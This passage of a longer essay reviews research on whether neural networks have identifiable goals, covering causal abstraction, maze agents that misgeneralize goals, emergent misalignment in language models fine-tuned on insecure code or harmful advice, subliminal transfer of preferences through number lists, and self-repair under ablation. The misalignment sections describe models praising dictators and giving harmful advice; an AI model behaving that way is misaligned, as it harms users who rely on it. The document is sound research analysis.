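For every intervention that the map ω covers, we must get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change, make it in the simple model and run that. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers have used this approach to analyse weather patterns, human brains and deep learning models.

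### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues' example comes from a test that psychologists use on children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs have the same relation, either matching or not matching. For two circles and two stars, the answer is "yes" because both pairs match. For a circle with a star and a square with a triangle, the answer is also "yes" because neither pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons have not succeeded.

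The natural algorithm has three steps. *B*₁ is 1 if the first two objects match and 0 otherwise. *B*₂ does the same for the other two. The answer *C* is 1 if *B*₁ equals *B*₂. Each step is an XNOR gate, a circuit element that outputs 1 when its two inputs agree.

The network receives four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

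The sum *d*₁ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the distance between the first two numbers, and *d*₂ = *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the distance between the other two. A second layer combines these, and the output is

*y* = max(0, |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂))

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything larger means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | *d*₁, *d*₂ | \|*d*₁ − *d*₂\| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂) | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
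| Same | Same | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

Geiger and colleagues' paper gives the last two weights as 0.99, but the network answers the fourth case correctly only if they are −0.99.

To match the network with the algorithm, τ assigns *B*₁ the value 1 if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal and 0 if not, and it assigns *B*₂ a value from *h*₃ and *h*₄ in the same way. "Different" thus has two realizers, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, so the first pair matches, the second does not, and the network outputs "no". We then overwrite *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values for a first pair of 1, 0. The first pair now counts as different, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 1, and the output changes to "yes". The algorithm gives the same result when we set *B*₁ to 0. Using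 the values for 0, 1 instead also changes the output to "yes", so the choice of realizer makes no difference. Researchers call such an edit an interchange intervention because it replaces some activations with those from another input.

The match fails if someone forces the units to *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 1, values that no input produces. τ maps them to "same", but in the network they amount to a distance of 2. The match also depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. With the input 200, 0, 1, 0, neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes". But *d*₁ is 200 and *d*₂ is 1, which gives *y* = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network answers "no". It makes this mistake whenever the smaller distance is not zero and the larger is more than 199 times the smaller. Testing all sixteen inputs made of zeros and ones would not reveal it.

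### Finding variables that no single unit holds

That network was designed by hand so that particular units correspond to *B*₁ and *B*₂. Trained networks rarely have such a clear correspondence. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the same task and could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of units. They could match them after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the layer by weighted sums of its units instead of by individual units.

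The corridor network, for example, moves towards the coin in wide corridors if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is positive, so neither unit alone holds the goal. Let *u* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *v* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, which is a rotation and a change of scale. Patterns A and B both have *u* = 3, and C and D both have *u* = −3, so *u* holds the goal and *v* holds the rest. Replacing *u* with −3 in pattern A, where *v* = 1, gives *h*₁ = −1 and *h*₂ = −2. This is pattern D, and the network goes to the wall, as the goal-level model predicts.

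The same procedure fails in narrow corridors. Setting *u* to 3 in pattern C, where *v* = −1, produces pattern B, which realizes "seek coin" but leads to the wall in a narrow corridor. The two sides of the equation for causal abstraction agree only for wide corridors.

Geiger and colleagues define implementation in two stages. They first translate the network's variables one-to-one into new ones, so that no information is lost, and then group the new variables into the variables of the algorithm. The definition does not specify which translations to allow.

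### Can every network implement every algorithm?

Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if any mapping between physical states and program states counts as implementation, claims that something implements a program become trivial. Many philosophers thought that requiring the mapping to preserve causal relations would solve the problem. David Chalmers, for example, required each part of the program's state to correspond to a part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts.

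Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction does not solve it if we allow every possible translation. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital pictures can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
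4. The network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

If any translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's intermediate values is allowed, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, under interventions that use only values arising from actual inputs. Each input produces distinct activations, so a translation can use them to identify the input and assign whatever intermediate values the algorithm would have had. It can also pick activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Since a translation exists for every such algorithm, finding one doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

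The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained translations of increasing complexity and measured interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. On the task with two pairs, non-linear translations were nearly perfect in every layer. Linear translations such as rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, so testing only those might suggest that the algorithm's variables are no longer there. The most complex translation achieved over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

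They also tested small language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names appears twice and then outputs the other. Of the sizes tested, only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear translations matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it applies only to models that solve the task.

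However, a different algorithm for the two pairs copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. By the theorem, a translation for it should exist, but accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of translation that Sutter and colleagues trained. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their translations. It seems that suitable translations always exist in principle but are not always found in practice.

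A natural remedy is to allow only simple translations. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, so they could be used to distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that had not. But networks may not store everything linearly. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store a list of symbols by using the direction of the activations for each symbol and their size for its position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model, but Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit on translations, which might miss a real goal if it is too strict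 and would find goals that aren't there if it is too loose.

### What makes a mapping informative

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. If we care only about one network's answers to a fixed list of inputs, even a contrived translation tells us how to control those answers. But they reply that we almost always want more than this. We usually want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a good explanation should help predict both.

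A child who compares pairs of faces by the three-step algorithm should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, once she can tell up from down. The algorithm explains this because the same internal variable, whether the two things match, can take its value from arrows as well as from faces, whereas a codebook would have no entry for arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, in which causal variables found with linear translations helped to predict how models would handle variants of a task that were difficult for other prediction methods. If the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira.

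This reply is right about what we want, but it needs a stricter test than researchers usually apply. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they had not used to fit the translations, and the randomly initialised models still passed. The held-out sentences were of the same type as those used for fitting, so the translation had learned enough to supply the answers itself. A better test would fit the translation on one type of input and freeze it before trying another, such as the mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. Researchers could also repeat the procedure on an untrained network. If the accuracy is about the same, it comes from the translation and not from anything the network learned in training.

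Restricting the translations would not be enough either. In the training mazes, the yellow thing and the line are always in the same place, so an algorithm that looks for the yellow thing and one that looks for the line give their internal variable the same value in every training maze. Every interchange between those mazes then has the same predicted result under both algorithms, and even the simplest translation that fits one algorithm fits the other. Telling the algorithms apart requires new inputs in which the yellow thing and the line are in different places.

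Geiger and colleagues also discuss a circuit that solves the two-pair task in an odd way. One part, *D*₁, records whether the first pair matches, and another, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part records whether the second pair matches. But *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so a translation can define *B*₂ as "*D*₁ equals *D*₂" and recover the three-step algorithm. To set *B*₁ to 0 in this circuit, we would have to replace the rules for both *D*₁ and *D*₂. Many people would deny that the circuit really follows the three steps. Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to a sense of what makes a good explanation, since the three steps may poorly predict how such a circuit would handle new inputs.

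Robertson and Wilson make a related point about levels in general. A purely descriptive level is easy to create, because any arbitrary choice of which details to leave out will produce one. For example, dropping decimal places from a description produces a new level, but we learn nothing from it.

### Equal behaviour, unequal responses to training

Two networks that give the same output for every input can still behave differently after further training. For example, suppose a network has two weights in a row, so that its output is *y* = *vwx*. One copy has *v* = 1 and *w* = 1, and the other has *v* = 10 and *w* = 0.1. Both give exactly *y* = *x* for every input, so given this input–output rule, the individual weights are irrelevant to the output.

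Now engineers retrain both networks to output 2 when *x* = 1, with the error (*vw* − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.001. Each step changes *v* in proportion to *w*, and *w* in proportion to *v*:

| Network | Weights before | Weights after one step | Output before | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1.002, 1.002 | 1 | 1.004 |
| 2 | 10, 0.1 | 10.0002, 0.12 | 1 | 1.200 |

The second network has moved about fifty times as far towards the new target. In Woodward's terms, the difference between the two lists of weights is irrelevant to the output while the weights stay the same, but relevant to how the networks respond to training. So even if two maze agents with different weights made the same choice in every possible maze, they might respond differently when engineers tried to train the preference for yellow out of them.

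### The list of conditions

The following list combines List and Menzies's result about difference-making with the work on irrelevance, closure and abstraction. No single author proposes it, and some of its conditions matter only for particular purposes.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it comes from | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realization-insensitivity | Networks that realize the goal in other ways behave in the same way | List and Menzies; Woodward | Predicting one network from tests on another |
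| Closure under intervention | When someone changes the goal, behaviour changes as the law predicts, however they make the change | Rosas and colleagues; Geiger and colleagues | Changing behaviour by editing the goal |
| A stated range of inputs | The law specifies the situations it covers, and researchers have tested it on varied examples from that range | Geiger and colleagues | Predicting behaviour outside the training distribution |
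| A restricted mapping | A rule simple enough to fail on an untrained network reads the goal from the microstate | Sutter and colleagues | Finding a goal by looking inside a network |
| Stability under retraining | Networks with the same goal still behave alike after the same further training | Geiger and colleagues | Predicting the next version of a model |
| A tolerated error | The law specifies how far its predictions may miss, and over how many steps | Woodward | Every use, since exact closure is rare |

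Someone who trains many small agents from one recipe and identifies their goals by watching them needs realization-insensitivity, a range and a tolerance, but not a mapping from microstates to goals. They also do not need stability under retraining if the agents will never be trained further. An engineer who wants to change what one large model pursues needs a mapping she can trust and evidence that her edits have the predicted effect, but she does not need results about other seeds.

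The tolerance has to specify a number of steps because small errors add up. Suppose pattern A keeps the goal "seek coin" with probability 0.90 at each step and pattern B with probability 0.88, and a network never switches between the two while it has that goal. A law that gives 0.89 is off by 0.01 at each step. But the chance of keeping the goal for ten steps is 35% in pattern A and 28% in pattern B, while the law gives 31%. For a safety guarantee, the tolerance would also have to apply to each input in the range, not just to the average.

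The conditions also conflict. If agents labelled "yellow-seeking" respond differently to red objects, researchers can repair the law in two ways. They can exclude red objects from the law's range, which keeps the label but loses the predictions that might matter most. Or they can split the label into agents that rely on red values and agents that rely on green values, which keeps the range but requires an extra test to tell them apart. Each new difference would require another such repair, and a law narrowed or split too many times would cover only the networks already tested.

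## Tests across separately trained networks

A single network has only one set of weights, so we can't learn from it whether the weights stop mattering once we know the network's goal. To find out, researchers have to train several networks, give them the same tests and compare the results. Maze agents are small enough for researchers to do this hundreds of times.

### A thousand maze agents

In the original test by Langosco and colleagues, the agent trained on yellow lines went to the yellow gem rather than the red line in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They reported that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds.

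When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the result in 2023, they found that the program shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of mazes, shrinking made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent that went to the gem may therefore have had no red line in its picture, so the 89% is weak evidence of a preference for yellow.

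They built a simpler version with mazes of five by five squares, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Each training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the seed, and ran each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent needed about four steps to reach an object and a randomly moving one about 96, so they used the number of steps to judge whether an agent was still competent. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

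Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. But when the line was green, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem.

This seems to be because some agents detect yellow by its red values and others by its green values, which reach the network as separate grids of numbers. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both, and may choose the line because of its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the red line did not divide the agents in the same way because the mazes' background textures contain unequal amounts of the three colours.

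Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent that relies on green should choose the green line here. In another test, it should choose a yellow gem over a red line, because it cannot detect the red line. The agents' choices in the first test accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

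### Which description survives a new seed

Nearly every agent went quickly to one of the objects. Most agents trained on textured backgrounds preferred a yellow gem to a red line. A preference for colour over shape did not hold across retraining, because agents trained with the same recipe made different choices when the line was green.

Whether an agent "relies on the green grid" also varies with the seed, but this description is more useful. If we learn from one test which grid an agent relies on, we can predict its choice in a different test. A local goal law has to make this kind of prediction possible. The maze study supports such a law for agents trained with this recipe, though with a large margin of error, and counts against a general law that agents trained on yellow lines seek yellow things.

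One of the study's experiments shows that the grid is not the whole explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line shows up in only one grid, so they expected the agents to agree. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. The two objects are equally red, so reliance on the red grid cannot explain the choice, and the researchers left it unexplained.

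They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line and testing each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another performed worse than a randomly moving agent when the lines were pure red, green or blue. If such behaviour occurs in 1 agent in 500, a sample of 100 agents would miss it about 82% of the time, so any law about these agents needs to allow explicitly for exceptions.

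The training recipe also has to be specified narrowly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents were trained on CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in 2% of levels were far more likely to collect it.

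The same game shows that even a single agent's goal can be hard to identify. The agent's network has one output that chooses moves, the actor, and another that estimates future reward, the critic. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stay at the wall.

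### Bad advice from one checkpoint

With large language models, researchers usually fine-tune one trained model (train it further on a small set of examples) and compare the resulting versions.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for dictators. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human values, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

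This looks like a promising case for a goal-level law. If many kinds of harmful training lead to the same internal state, "misaligned" might be a value of a goal-level variable, and we could use it to predict a model's behaviour without knowing what it was trained on.

In 2025 Soligo and colleagues looked for such a state in versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They took the difference between a model's average activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned answers, which gives a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarities between models with different harmful training were mostly above 0.8. Removing a direction found in one fine-tuned model also reduced misbehaviour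 in others.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether the same components are also involved. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. For each fine-tuned model, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. If each top five had been drawn at random from the 368 heads ranked, the expected number of heads on all three lists would be about 0.001. However, the lists were not entirely independent, because all three directions came from the same answers, written by the medical model.

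They then had each version answer nine questions 16 times, and repeated this after replacing the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model:

| Harmful training | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

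The top five heads clearly matter, although more than half of the medical version's misbehaviour remained. To test whether the three shared heads do the same job in each version, Haseeb and Tahir copied their outputs from one version into another. They then scored how much more probable a fixed misaligned answer was than an aligned one in the receiving model. The financial version's average score was 0.013 with its own outputs in the three heads, −0.107 with the original model's, and −0.037 with the medical version's. The medical outputs therefore recovered about 0.07 of the 0.12 lost. The average recovery was 0.59 for this pair and ranged from 0.83 to 1.19 for the other five, where 1 means that the copied outputs worked as well as the model's own.

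This is decent evidence that different harmful data can produce an interchangeable state, and it supports a local law. However, the law covers a very narrow type of network. All three versions started from the same checkpoint and used the same seed, so only the data differed. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge they have not shown that the same heads would matter after other training runs or in other architectures.

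### A structure that came before the harmful training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) suggests why the versions agree. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had received no harmful training process the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful and cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four domains, Nadaf took the subspace formed by the four directions in which the activations differed most. These subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones.

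Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations while fine-tuning the model on harmful data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Different harmful training had also shifted the activations of three published models in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

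If Nadaf is right, the three versions agree because they inherited the same structure, which each set of harmful data then activated. Similarly, the runs of the two-weight network ended at the same place when they all started from the weights 0.9 and 0.3. Such agreement can occur even if the details of the weights matter, and it gives us no reason to expect a model with a different ancestor to agree.

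The experiment is also seriously ambiguous. Removing the subspace stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task as well, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so other parts of the network may also be involved.

### Changing the harmful data

Li and colleagues argue that much of the agreement arises because medical, financial and sports advice have a similar format. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3.1, on several datasets and found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, the direction for medical advice had a similarity of 0.46 to the direction for the same advice rewritten as computer code.

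They also tried to repair a model trained on one kind of data by removing the direction found in a model trained on the other. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. So an engineer who assumed that "misaligned" was one state with one direction, and therefore removed the insecure-code direction, would have made this model worse.

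Li and colleagues proposed a different way to predict misbehaviour. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the average training question in the model's activations. After training, the models behaved worse on the closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with better behaviour. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. When they only instructed the models to be evil, the relation was inconsistent, with a correlation of −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another.

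This is a useful local generalization, but its predictions depend on how similar the situation is to the model's training examples. A goal-level law may let behaviour depend on the situation, but this dependence on the training examples means we can't apply the label "misaligned" without knowing the model's history.

Other work also finds that the details of the data matter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment spreads easily from one topic to another but much less easily from one task to another, such as from tutoring to writing critiques. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that much of a misaligned model's seemingly rapid recovery after a few good examples came from the lengths of the answers in the training data. When the researchers matched the lengths, further bad examples made the models misaligned again.

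### Do different base models agree?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then tried the same training on 12 open models from four families. For comparison, they also trained each open model on secure code, and they used two seeds for both kinds of training. Another language model rated the alignment of each model's completions from 0 to 10 on 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as affected if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

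Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (235 billion), were affected with both seeds. Three more were affected with one seed. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67).

The count exaggerates the disagreement a little. With the first seed, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse after insecure training, which was not significant, while Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points worse, which was. The two effects are almost the same size but were measured with different amounts of noise. Still, many models showed no significant effect with either seed, so it is not a general law that training on insecure code makes models broadly misaligned. It might hold for very large models, but two are too few to establish that. The outcome also depends on when training stops. Across the affected runs, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task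 before any misalignment appeared.

The models could still share an internal state when they do misbehave. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested this in four models from different companies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters each. After training on insecure code, all four put code into answers where it did not belong, and the number of such answers rose from 4 out of 115 to between 43 and 76. This is a much weaker symptom than praising dictators, and a model could show it without any harmful aim.

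Within each model, subtracting its own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. In three of the four models, control directions did not match this reduction. Syed then fitted a linear formula that converts one model's activations into another's and used it to convert the directions. In six of the 12 pairings, a converted direction reduced the count by 13 to 46 answers, but random directions of the same size did about as well, so the receiving models may be easy to disturb. So far, the evidence for a shared misaligned state is limited to models with a common ancestor.

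### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found another way to test how alike two networks are. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, did not occur when the teacher and student started from different initial weights.

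A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why initial weights might matter. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and that acquiring the preference changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Let *g* list how strongly the output for a given input responds to each weight. The teacher's output then changes by about *g* · *d*, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the student takes one step with learning rate η to reduce its squared error, its weights change by 2η(*g* · *d*)*g*. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, we multiply by *d*:

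student's change · *d* = 2η(*g* · *d*)²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, gets neither closer nor further away, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its output depends differently on its weights, and the gap between the two outputs no longer comes only from the preference. The result can then be positive or negative.

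Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed in October 2026 that a shared start helps but is not necessary. They used Pythia, a family of small language models that researchers have trained repeatedly with different initial weights and data orders. For each pairing of teacher and student, they counted how often the student's probability of naming the animal was higher than that of every control student, which had trained on numbers from a model without the preference:

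| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

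Every row has several times as many successes as chance would produce. But the gains in the last column exclude failed runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller. In the OLMo family, models that shared only their training text passed on preferences slightly more strongly than models that shared only their initial weights.

Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be quite crude. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only the original frequencies, students still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo.

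It is doubtful whether what passes between the models is a goal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that had a preference for wolves. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. During training, every list of numbers came with the standard instruction "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." With that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal. Without any instruction, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% of a model with no such training. A preference that appears mainly under one particular instruction is not a convincing case of a goal. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when they trained all the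 weights, although Tang and colleagues later produced it that way in a small Pythia model.

The student may also pick up a preference related to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that such preferences fall into clear clusters across the models it examines, which hints that different models share some organisation.

The generalization that a student trained on the output of an elephant-loving teacher comes to love elephants is thus at best a local law. It holds well for copies of one model and weakly for models that share only part of their history. The weak transfer between unrelated models is some evidence that they encode the same preference differently. If they encoded it the same way, we would expect the teacher's numbers to affect them all to about the same degree.

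### Larger models with similar preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and found that the choices of larger, more capable models were more alike. This is the result most favourable to a general law. If it holds up, we could predict some of a new model's preferences without examining its weights.

However, large models might agree because they learn from much of the same public text and their developers train them to be helpful in similar ways. A model trained on different data by a company with different aims would be a better test. The result also links a model's size to its stated preferences, whereas a goal-level law has to link preferences to behaviour. The maze agents agreed on every yellow line but behaved differently from one another when the line was green. To find out whether large models are different, researchers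 could measure the preferences of several unrelated models, use only these to predict what each will do in a task that involves no questions about preferences, and check whether the same prediction rule works for all of them.

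## Redundancy and repair inside a single network

Networks from different training runs can produce the same behaviour in different ways. A single network may also have more than one way to produce an output, which complicates the search for a goal inside it. Researchers often use ablation, disabling a component to see whether the behaviour changes. If other parts of the network make up for the loss, an important component can look unimportant.

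### Removing one layer of a language model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. (Thomas McGrath is not the McGrath who wrote with Russin.) They gave the model 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

A language model scores every possible next word. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the scores. Researchers can measure a layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred word, with all other outputs held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output for a different prompt and let the later layers recompute theirs.

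For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When they disabled attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred word also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer there added 2 points, disabling it would typically lower the score by only about 0.6.

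This model showed such self-repair even though its developers had trained it without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair.

### Rescaling and counterweights

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads in several model families running on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later layers. The amount of repair varied widely from word to word rather than holding at a fixed rate such as 70%, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

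Part of the repair requires no response from other heads or neurons. Before a model turns its running total into scores, a step called layer normalization divides the total by *S*, a number proportional to its overall size. If disabling a head changes *S* to *S*′, and nothing else responds, then

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the preferred word has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and disabling the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 because dividing by a smaller number slightly raises every other contribution. The total usually shrinks after an ablation, probably because many components push it in the same direction. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect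 on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

They also found neurons that subtract part of what an earlier head adds. If a head adds *x* and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, together they add 0.3*x*. Disabling the head stops the subtraction too, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition is the general explanation of self-repair. They asked four language models to judge factual statements as true or false, using pairs that differed in only one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal value to their value for the opposite statement and recorded how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. For most units the result was close to a straight line:

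contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the opposite value. "Own" is what the unit contributes independently of the main neurons, and γ is how strongly it responds to them. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights. A counterweight with γ = −0.7 and no contribution of its own contributes −0.7 in the intact model and 0 when λ is 0. It was already opposing the verdict in the intact model, so the ablation did not switch on a backup.

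In this experiment, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the effect. This doesn't refute the 30% estimate, because the tasks differed and giving a neuron its opposite value doesn't necessarily shrink the running total the way disabling a head does. The study covers only one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose units whose weights link them to words for truth and falsehood.

If self-repair happens because one head takes over another's job, the network has two realizers of the same function. If it happens because a counterweight relaxes, there is only one mechanism, and the recovered score is not evidence that anything else supplied the missing fact. So if Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is weaker evidence of multiple realization than it first appears.

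### When an ablation changes nothing

An ablation may leave the output unchanged because the component does nothing, but there are other explanations. In these toy networks, *y* is the output and researchers disable *a* by setting it to 0:

| Role of *a* | Network | *y* before and after disabling *a* | What reveals the role of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | *y* = *b* + 0 × *a*, with *a* = *b* = 1 | 1, 1 | Changing *a* has no effect, whatever else researchers disable or hold fixed |
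| Has a backup | *y* = the larger of *a* and *b*, with *a* = *b* = 1 | 1, 1 | Disabling *a* and *b* together reduces *y* to 0 |
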